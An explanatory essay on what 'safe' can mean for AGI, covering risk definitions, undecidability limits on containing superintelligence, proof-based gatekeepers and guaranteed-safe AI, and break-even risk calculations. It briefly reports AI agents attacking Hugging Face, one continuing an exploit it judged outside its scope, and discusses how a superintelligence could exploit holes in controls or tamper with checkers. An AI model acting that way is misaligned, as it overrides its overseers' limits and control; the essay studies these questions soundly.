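# Whether a safe path to AGI exists, and what "safe" can mean when zero risk is unattainable

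## What the question asks and what "safe" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning, writing and planning. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Companies and governments pursue AGI because intelligence helps with almost everything, including medicine and science. Intelligence is also the source of the worry about AGI, because a system that can out-plan the people in charge of it may be impossible to correct if it pursues the wrong goal.

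Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Successful alignment would remove the danger of a system pursuing something else, but not the danger of misuse, because some users intend terrible things. In either case, the outcome to fear is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur if AI took lasting control and people survived but no longer decided anything that matters.

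Nobody can promise that building AGI carries no risk of this kind. Anyone who calls a path to AGI safe therefore has to say how much risk remains and why that much is acceptable.

### Risk, once and every year

The usual technical definition of risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It appears in *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, third edition, 2014), a handbook for standards writers published jointly by the international standards federations ISO and IEC. One way to combine the two is to multiply them, so with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to about 80 million expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of "risk" to mean the product, within risk analysis, to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power.

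Eighty million certain deaths and a 1% chance of extinction have about the same expected death toll, but they are different harms. The first would be a horror on the scale of the Second World War, though most of the world would carry on afterwards, while the second would most likely kill nobody but might kill everyone. People also say "a 1% risk" when they mean the probability alone, which is fine as long as everyone has the same harm in mind.

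Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe from introducing advanced AI. Background risk is the yearly risk people face without advanced AI, which includes individual death from disease or old age and catastrophe from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the background risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, it would come to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. Someone who declines a 1% transition risk therefore still faces the background risk, as does someone who accepts it, unless the AI reduces the background risk.

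### Why the question concerns a path

A path is a sequence of decisions to develop, test, deploy, delay or stop. Asking only whether a particular AI system is safe would leave out most of what people can choose. Suppose one laboratory releases a trained system to every customer in the week that training ends, while another keeps an identical system offline for two years, lets only a few dozen testers use it, and will abandon it if it tries to sabotage a test. The chance of catastrophe differs even though the systems are the same. Harm can also come before release, or from a use that the designer did not intend. For ordinary products, ISO and IEC already ask designers to consider the whole life cycle, from design to disposal, including reasonably foreseeable misuse.

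Risk also accumulates across successive systems. If ten systems each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one is 9.6%, even though each developer could truthfully report a risk of 1%. Building a harmless AGI may not remove the danger either. If a careful laboratory's AGI is too weak to change what others can do, a careless laboratory can still build a dangerous one a year later.

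Philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) distinguishes between what a thing is safe against and what it means to be safe against that. By custom, bridge designers are responsible for a collapse but not for people who throw objects at the ships below. For AGI, the relevant danger is existential catastrophe from misaligned systems or misuse. Fraud and lost jobs matter too, but a path to AGI could lead to both and still be safe in this sense. What it means to be safe against existential catastrophe is harder to specify, because "safe" has at least four meanings.

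### Four meanings and one imagined system

Suppose that developing and running an AGI system carries a 1% chance of human extinction. This figure and the other facts in the example are hypothetical, and experts' real estimates of the risk vary widely. A regulator has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for this risk. If all goes well, the system's medical discoveries will save 200 million people now alive from an early death. Another year of testing would halve the risk, with little downside for anyone.

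In the strictest sense, called absolute safety, a thing is safe only if it cannot cause the harm in question. The imagined system is not safe in this sense, and would not be even if its risk were one in a billion.

"Safe" can also mean that the risk lies below a stated threshold. At 1% the system exceeds the regulator's limit a hundredfold.

Others call a thing safe when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. The system meets this standard, because a 99% chance of saving 200 million people amounts to 198 million expected lives saved, against 80 million expected deaths. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) rejected the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore regardless of the benefits, and argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits. The calculation above counts only people alive now. Extinction would also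 prevent every later generation, and counting those people would give a very different total.

In the last sense, a system is safe if its developers have reduced the risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule engineers call ALARP. According to *Contributions to risk management*, the rule requires people to take each risk-reducing measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Another year of testing would avert 40 million expected deaths at very little cost, so the system doesn't meet this standard until someone does that testing.

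| Meaning of "safe" | Verdict on the 1% system | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is impossible | Unsafe | Nothing short of zero risk |
| Risk is below a stated threshold | Unsafe | A limit above 1% |
| Expected benefit exceeds expected harm | Safe | A benefit of fewer than about 81 million lives |
| Risk is as low as practicable | Unsafe | The extra year of testing, if no other practicable measure remains |

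Two of these reversals can happen without any change in the risk, because the regulator can move the limit or economists can revise their estimate of the benefit. Under the practicability rule, a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone would pass if its developers had run out of affordable ways to make it safer. This is a reason to doubt that the rule is enough by itself when the harm is this large.

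### Lowrance and the relative meaning

Every meaning of "safe" except absolute safety allows some risk to remain. In *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia entry, Hansson calls this relative safety: harm is unlikely but not impossible. He holds that "safe" in everyday speech often means absolutely safe, an ideal engineers can approach but never reach. However, *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015), a study of ordinary usage, found that people frequently use "safe" in the comparative, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people also call one glass "emptier" than another while still taking "empty" to mean completely empty.

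The best-known statement of the relative meaning comes from William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the result of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. The philosopher Carl Mitcham quotes its definition in *Risk and Safety*, "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Harold Davis explained what this implies in *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial that September. Scientists, he wrote, can only measure or estimate risk, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether it is acceptable. An AI researcher who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and then calls the system safe has therefore added a value judgement to the estimate, and technical knowledge gives no special authority on that judgement.

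People may accept a risk because they do not understand it, so Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, as Mitcham reports, added to the definition that the judgement must rest on adequate knowledge. Langdon Winner objected to the whole approach. Safety campaigns once had the clear goal of removing a danger from the workplace, and he feared that people would lose sight of that goal once the task became weighing and comparing disputed risks. His objection is stronger where a factory could simply replace a toxic solvent than where the only sure way to remove the hazard is not to build the technology. An opponent of AGI may well answer, however, that people should consider not building it.

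A further objection is that acceptability depends on benefits in a way that safety does not. People who fled slavery in the American South risked severe punishment or death. For many of them the risk was acceptable, given what they were leaving, but it would be strange to call the escape safe. This is a good objection as a point about English, and it also counts against the benefit-and-harm meaning, under which a large enough benefit can make almost anything "safe". For a decision about AGI, the choice of word matters less, provided people state the risk separately from the reasons for taking it.

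### The wording of Guide 51

Standards writers adopted a definition close to Lowrance's. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk" and added that there can be no absolute safety. The 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. It uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

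None of these versions contains a number. DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority?*, a 2015 essay from a Norwegian risk-management company, describes two ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. One is to draw a clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and the other is to leave a grey area in which engineers weigh further safety against cost and other aims. An airline pilot completing a checklist before take-off works in the first way, while the aircraft's designers worked in the second. Guide 51 allows for both, since its considerations for setting a tolerable risk include social values, cost-effectiveness and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable.

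The 2014 edition corrects the popular belief that "safe" means protected from all hazards, explaining it instead as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This wording suits AGI badly. Read literally, it counts a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction as safe, because the harm is unlikely. It also leaves out hazards that nobody has yet recognised. The formal definition avoids the first problem, because a society may refuse to tolerate an unlikely harm if it is severe enough, but it does not solve the second.

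### How well anyone knows the risk

Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety depends on how well people know the risk as well as on how large it is. Möller had begun the argument a year earlier in *Analysing Safety* (2005), where he pointed out that every evaluation of real-world risk is an estimate, so defining safety as simply the inverse of risk leaves out gaps in knowledge. His thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), concludes that making something safer has to include reducing uncertainty.

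Hansson uses ships as an example. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed that the ship could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis shows a minute chance of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson says that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Safety factors in construction have a similar purpose. They guard against five sources of failure, three of which are faults in the theory or its use: an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, an unknown kind of failure, and human error.

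A defender of the simpler view could reply that if the calculation may be wrong, the analyst should raise the estimate to allow for that, and then a probability is enough. This is partly right, but a single probability doesn't distinguish two cases that a decision-maker should treat differently. One estimate of 1% might come from thousands of comparable trials, and another might be the average of guesses that run from nearly zero to 30%. More study will hardly change the first but could change the second a lot, which is a reason to study before acting. No estimate of extinction risk from AGI can be of the well-tested kind, since nobody can observe a run of extinctions. Mitcham repeats a claim by Kristin Shrader-Frechette that risk assessments usually err by four to six orders of magnitude, mostly on the low side. A 1% estimate can be too low by at most two orders of magnitude, because a probability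 can't exceed 100%, but an error of even one would mean the risk is 10%.

### The 50% bar

Some of the people most worried about AGI use a very lenient definition of "safe". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies alignment and has long been pessimistic about it. In a 2022 post, Soares used Yudkowsky's definition, under which an AGI counts as "safe" if the probability that its deployment kills over a billion people is 50% or lower. An AGI with exactly a 50% probability would carry at least 500 million expected deaths and still count as safe. The imagined 1% system is well within this limit.

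The bar expresses a view about where the technical difficulty lies, and neither of them was saying that a 50% chance of a billion deaths is acceptable. Yudkowsky holds that a powerful AGI built with current techniques would kill everyone with near certainty, and that almost all of the work is in getting the risk down from there. Soares compares the task to finding a probabilistic circuit, a device that gives the right answer only some of the time. Once someone has a circuit that is right 51% of the time, it is easy to make it much more reliable. Running it 10,000 times independently and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 98% of the time. Similarly, he expects that anyone who could bring a useful AGI's chance of disaster down to 50% could bring it much lower.

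The word "useful" is essential to the definition. Soares grants that people can already build AI systems that will not destroy the world. He wants an AGI strong enough to end the period in which one group after another could build a lethal one. He fears that talk of "safety" invites researchers to build something harmless and irrelevant and then declare success. He also dislikes the suggestion that safety means never taking a risk. His larger goal is a very good long-term future, and he thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligence to achieve it.

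The circuit comparison is the weak point because majority voting relies on running the circuit again after a wrong answer, and humanity would not get another try. The improvement from 50% to 1% would have to come from understanding that people gained beforehand. Soares finds it plausible that they would have that understanding by then, but offers this as an intuition. If he is wrong, a system could meet the definition and still be appallingly dangerous.

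### Changing the meaning halfway

The most common error in arguments about safety is to change the meaning of the word partway through. In *Safety Engineering*, Hansson blames the ambiguity between absolute and relative safety for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. *How Safe Is 'Safe?'*, a column in the Los Alamos Daily Post, notes that the meaning can change between a question and its reply.

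The impossibility of perfect safety does not by itself make a 1% chance of extinction acceptable. One could argue for building AGI on the grounds that nothing is perfectly safe, not even walking to work, so it is unreasonable to demand that AGI be perfectly safe, and a 1% chance of extinction is therefore no reason to hold back. The first two claims are reasonable, but they concern absolute safety. The conclusion needs a threshold for acceptable risk or a comparison of benefit with harm, and the argument contains neither, so the same reasoning would apply equally to a 40% chance of extinction.

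Opponents of AGI make the same mistake in reverse when they treat a lack of absolute safety as a lack of relative safety. They argue that a system is unsafe if its developers admit they cannot rule out a catastrophe, and that nobody may release an unsafe product. But the admission shows only that the system is not absolutely safe, and the ban on unsafe products makes sense only if "safe" is relative, since an absolute standard would also ban aeroplanes and aspirin. Their conclusion might still be right, because a society could well refuse to tolerate a 1% chance of extinction, but someone has to argue for that refusal.

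Practicability and acceptability are related but not synonymous, as a speaker named Wachter told members of the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). He regards practicability as a largely technical matter that safety professionals can settle, and acceptable risk as a value judgement at a higher level. A developer can also conflate the two by reasoning, "We have taken every practicable precaution, so the system is safe, so we may deploy it."

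Guide 51 recommends replacing the word "safe" with the objective wherever possible, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". Similarly, a "safe path to AGI" would become a path on which the estimated chance of existential catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, on stated evidence, under a limit set by a named body. A critic can then dispute the estimate, the evidence, the limit or the body's right to set it.

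## Whether absolute safety can be had

Some critics of AGI demand absolute safety. Whether that demand is reasonable is an ethical question, separate from the mathematical and engineering question of whether anyone could meet it.

### The case for zero risk

One view is that no chance of extinction from AGI is acceptable, however small, because extinction can't be undone. After a plane crash, people can compensate the victims' families, find out what went wrong and build a better plane, but extinction would leave no one to do any of this. It would also kill billions of people who had no say in the decision to build AGI, and no one would be alive to benefit from what AGI might have done for medicine or science.

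The way risk accumulates also supports this position. If humanity accepted a 1% chance of extinction once a decade, each time for a good reason, it would have about an even chance of lasting 690 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. However, this argument shows only that the risks must shrink fast enough, not that they must be zero. If the risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the total could never exceed 2%.

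Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, demanded near-perfect safety in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argued that any method of controlling a superintelligence will be merely probabilistic, and that the system will exploit any hole in it, however small. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, replied to him that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution is either good enough or not. Hunt is right if a hole exists and a superintelligence is bound to find it. But "probabilistic" may also mean that a solution has a 1% chance of having any hole, in which case there is a 99% chance that a superintelligence would have nothing to exploit, however intelligent it is.

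### The paralysis objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of harm must be before imposing it on someone no longer violates that person's rights. If any risk at all were a violation, nobody could drive to work or light a stove in a block of flats, because either could kill someone else. Hansson agrees that a strict right against all risk from others would make social life impossible. He keeps the right but allows exceptions for risks that belong to a fair system of risk-taking from which the exposed person benefits. Pedestrians, for example, put up with the risk from drivers and get ambulances and deliveries in return.

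Defenders of zero risk can reply that extinction is different in kind and that their rule applies only to it. That would permit cooking and driving, but it would still forbid many other activities that carry a minute chance of extinction, such as virus research, a military exercise by a nuclear power, or even raising a child, who might grow up to start a pandemic. Anyone who dismisses these risks as too small to count has adopted a threshold above zero. The risk from AGI may well exceed that threshold, but someone has to show that it does.

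Inaction can also carry a risk of extinction. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting Earth and killing everyone. A deflection mission would almost certainly remove the danger, but has a one-in-a-million chance of turning a miss into a hit. If a rule against all extinction risk covers every risk that people could prevent, it forbids both launching the mission and doing nothing. If it covers only the risks that people create, it is consistent, but it forbids the mission and leaves the 10% risk in place. AGI raises the same problem if it would reduce the background risk from pandemics or war. Nobody knows whether it would, but a rule against all risk should still be sensible if it does.

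A more workable rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total chance of extinction and let other benefits decide only when options tie. This avoids paralysis and still treats extinction as a special kind of harm. However, it would require people to build AGI if doing so lowered the total even slightly, and to give up any other benefit for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. The difference in kind between extinction and other harms is a good reason to limit the risk of extinction much more strictly, but it does not justify a limit of zero.

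Someone can oppose AGI without demanding zero risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of a group that wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. The institute's researchers think the risk is enormous, which is a reason to stop under almost any rule about acceptable risk.

### No single test for every program

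Testing cannot show that a system is absolutely safe, because it covers only the cases that someone tried. A mathematical proof might, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that one kind of proof is impossible. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input. Running the program doesn't always reveal the answer, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

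Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and any input and correctly determine whether running the program on that input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T finishes, so it is harmful exactly when T halts on I. We could therefore find out whether T halts on I by applying Harm to HaltHarm. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

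Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and that the state of the world, which it takes as its input, can include any program's input. Predicting whether it will do harm then seems to require a general procedure for deciding whether a program halts, and no such procedure exists. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, in the sense of letting it act only when it will not harm people.

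They note that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting what a particular program will do, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program has some property, works only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think a system able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They write that, at best, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

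### Proofs about one program

The next month, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers have even proved that an operating system works as specified. The researchers added that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, though they granted that a complex system may still have unforeseen consequences.

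The restriction makes an AI agent less useful, because much of its value comes from writing and running new programs. But a developer doesn't need to decide whether every program is harmful. A gatekeeper can let a program run only if it comes with a valid proof that it is harmless, and block everything else. If the proofs are about the right property, no harmful program gets through, and the positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe can consist entirely of harmless programs that were blocked.

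Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows what such a gatekeeper has to give up. He imagines an AI assistant whose programs must never open a certain safe. One of its programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742, so a gatekeeper who insists on proof has to block it for now. More rules would not remove the difficulty entirely, because any reliable rulebook of *n* bits omits some permissible program of about *n* bits. A time limit makes every case checkable in principle, but a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs.

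These hard cases were rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and he concludes that they are adversarial rather than typical. But random programs are a poor guide to a superintelligence looking for a way past the gatekeeper. Even so, disguising a program does not help it past a gatekeeper who blocks everything that lacks a proof.

A related proposal is to build the AI from parts whose properties have already been proved. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no test can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommend systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs, though at 300 bits there are more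 inputs than atoms in the observable universe. A method that needs less computation is to have a "judge" program check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default.

With the filter in place, safety depends on the judge. An AGI's judge would have to recognise whether a piece of code or a business plan leads to disaster, which is most of the original problem. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail once a system runs in a loop, as agents do, because the judge examines outputs one at a time. They acknowledge that making a system halt allows its alignment to be checked but does not make it aligned, so the title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result.

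An AGI might also rewrite itself after it has been checked. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a single fixed, finite system can be checkable, but shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can stay certified. This seems too strong. A system could limit itself to changes for which it has a proof that the new version keeps the safety property and follows the same rule for future changes. It would reject many good changes because it couldn't find a proof, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as a loss of generality. That loss is real, but it is the same kind the gatekeeper has, and the theorem doesn't establish how large it would be.

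### A theorem that depends on its definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

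In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system called A judges whether programs always finish. Someone writes a program that runs A to check whether the program itself finishes. If A answers that it finishes, the program runs forever, and if A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. Answering "it finishes" would make that answer false, so if A is safe, it gives some other answer and the program finishes. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program finishes, but A cannot say so. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

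The same trick works on people, for example with the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence". If Alice never says anything false, she can never assert it, so it is true, and her friends can say so. We wouldn't conclude from this that Alice lacks human-level intelligence. An AI system could likewise fail every puzzle of this kind and still be an AGI in the usual sense.

The definition of safety is just as far from the ordinary one. It requires only that a system never give a wrong answer, even in arithmetic, so a system that correctly answered every question about how to make a plague would count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan do extend the theorem to systems that check whether a program enters "harmful" states. They also show that even if a system's stated probabilities can be wrong by up to 25 percentage points, it must still abstain on some program that provably halts with at least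 99% probability. Retraining the system to handle that program doesn't help for long, since someone can write a new one for the retrained system.

They describe these as worst-case results and accept that a system could solve a vast number of other problems. The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which better describes what they proved.

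### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case that people cannot fully control advanced AI, drawing on several fields instead of depending on any one theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he had noted that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, but he also cited a consensus among researchers that attempts to confine a powerful AI will eventually fail. Hunt, who relies on Yampolskiy, argues that because people cannot understand how AI works or predict what it will do even today, they have no hope of controlling it once it is much smarter.

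People can set reliable limits on some things they cannot predict. A beginner cannot predict a chess engine's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if a separate, simple program rejects illegal moves. This works because chess has exact rules and the engine cannot tamper with the program that checks its moves. Nobody has written comparable rules for a system that acts in the world, and such a system might be able to tamper with whatever checks its actions.

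If people can't fully control AGI, absolute safety is impossible, but the remaining risk could be one in a billion or 90%. In a Scientific American exchange, Yampolskiy guessed that safety research might raise the chance of an aligned, controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt guessed from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Neither guess follows from the impossibility of full control. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has formally established that control is possible is better supported, and it is a good reason to ask developers for evidence before they build.

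### World model, specification and verifier

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check, so people could ask a powerful AI they do not trust to write a program and a proof that it meets their requirements. A short, simple checker would then verify each line of the proof. If every line is valid, the program meets the requirements, no matter who wrote the proof or why. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build hardware that will not run any code without such a proof. Even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Undecidability does not rule out this approach, because the AI only has to find one useful program that has a proof.

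David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, if feasible, err on the side of caution.
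- The safety specification is the property that people want the system to have.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

For example, an AI might control the chlorine in a town's drinking water. The world model describes how the chlorine dose and the flow of water determine the concentration, and how inaccurate the sensors can be. The specification sets a maximum concentration. The verifier proves that, if the model is correct, the chance of exceeding that maximum in any year is below one in a million.

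This would be a much better guarantee than a good record in tests, but it holds only if the model is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, perhaps because nobody mapped an old pipe, and that if it is, the chance of exceeding the maximum is 10% a year. The overall risk is then at least 0.1% a year, a thousand times the proven figure. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead would barely lower the overall risk.

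A model that usually predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or later updates. The danger is greater when an AI uses the model to search for good plans, because a plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it.

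The specification can also be wrong. If it limits only chlorine, the AI could still shut off the town's water or let in lead. For an AGI, the specification would have to exclude existential catastrophe without naming every way to cause one, and a verifier cannot use a phrase like "permanent loss of humanity's prospects". Writing down a limit also does not enforce it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one agent that described the exploit as outside its intended scope and then continued, partly because its peers were doing the same.

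Even with a correct model and specification, a proof about software normally assumes that the chip executes the code as written. But chips have design flaws, and stray radiation can flip a bit. The people in charge may also switch off the checker when it blocks something urgent, and a rival company may decide not to use one.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would take a model of the human body far beyond anything biologists have. Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that a cautious model is enough, one that treats every unfamiliar molecule as deadly. That guarantee might well hold, but it would rule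 out new medicines, which are among the main reasons to want AGI. Dickson's critique is therefore stronger against guarantees for systems that do new things in biology or politics than against guarantees for a water treatment plant.

For general-purpose agents, the approach was still mostly a plan in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn, and keep correcting, a world model that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error in a learned model's simplifications, or guaranteed that a change in an agent's behaviour would be safe. These are useful parts of a solution, but Großmann lists results showing how much computation verification can require. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer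 as the network grows. He notes that these are worst-case results and that narrow systems may be much easier to verify.

Developers can make verification easier by building less general systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical work. It gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping human control, because driving is all it can do. Neither this car nor most of the systems that anyone can now hope to prove much about would be an AGI.

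## How much risk the benefits could justify

A system that nobody can prove safe may still be worth building if its benefits are large enough. How large they must be depends heavily on what would happen if nobody built it, or if someone built it later.

Suppose a laboratory could launch an AGI today with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the alternative is that nobody ever builds one, everything AGI might do for medicine and wealth counts in favour of launching. If the alternative is to launch in two years, after testing has cut the risk to 2%, then launching today brings the benefits two years sooner but adds eight percentage points of risk. If a careless rival is about to launch an equally capable system with a 30% risk, launching first might reduce the danger.

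Developers can easily abuse this last comparison. It holds only if the launch stops the rival. If the rival launches anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 37%, higher than from either launch alone. Two laboratories can also each cite the other as a reason to hurry when both would have been willing to wait. A laboratory that says others will build AGI anyway should therefore show that they would, and that its own launch would stop them.

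The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected benefits of launching AGI equal the expected losses. It depends on the alternative to launching, so a break-even risk of 50% compared with never building AGI doesn't justify taking a 50% risk when people could wait.

### Roulette or surgery

Hunt and Yampolskiy have called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette. In roulette, one chamber in six holds a bullet, so the chance of death is about 17%, and anyone who puts the gun down is unharmed.

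In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks this comparison is misplaced. He instead compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who expects to live for several more months. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will do so before long, and successful surgery would bring many more years in better health. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and those now alive are on course to die within a few decades.

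Comparing AGI development to Russian roulette implies that people who decline the gamble will be fine, while comparing it to risky surgery implies that they will die soon without it and that nothing else can save them. Surgery is the closer comparison for an individual, although a healthy 30-year-old can wait much longer for a safer operation than a patient with a few months to live. Roulette is closer for humanity as a whole, because new people are born as others die, and although humanity faces some background risk of catastrophe, no known threat will wipe it out within decades.

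Much of the disagreement about AGI is about whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who might come to exist. Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view.

### Forty years against 1,400

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and leave everyone with the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

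Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so the break-even risk is about 97%. Even at a 90% risk of extinction, expected remaining life would be 140 years, more than three times what people have now.

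The break-even risk depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans, which here is 35 to 1. It would be the same for a heart patient who has six months to live but could live 17.5 years after a successful operation. Some patients might accept an operation that kills 97 people out of 100, but many would not, which suggests that life expectancy isn't all they care about.

A more general formula allows for the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Since life expectancy at a constant risk *m* is 1/*m*, not launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

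*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life makes a much bigger difference. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a break-even risk of 33.3% for a launch that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, or 66.7% if life is also twice as good.

Putting most weight on the 20-year gain lowers the break-even risk less than one might expect. If success has a 90% chance of giving 60 years and a 10% chance of giving 1,400, the average is 194 years and the break-even risk is still 79%, because the unlikely long life accounts for most of the average.

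### Later years and extra years

The 97% figure also values a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Bostrom considers a modest discount rate of 3%, so each year counts about 3% less than the one before. Discounting works like an extra yearly risk of death, so we can add 0.03 to both *m*₀ and *m*₁. The break-even risk becomes 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44%, which is less than half the undiscounted figure. This agrees with his tables, in which launching immediately is best at a 20% risk and never launching is best at 50%, if there is no prospect of making the system safer. Whether people should discount their own later years at all is debatable.

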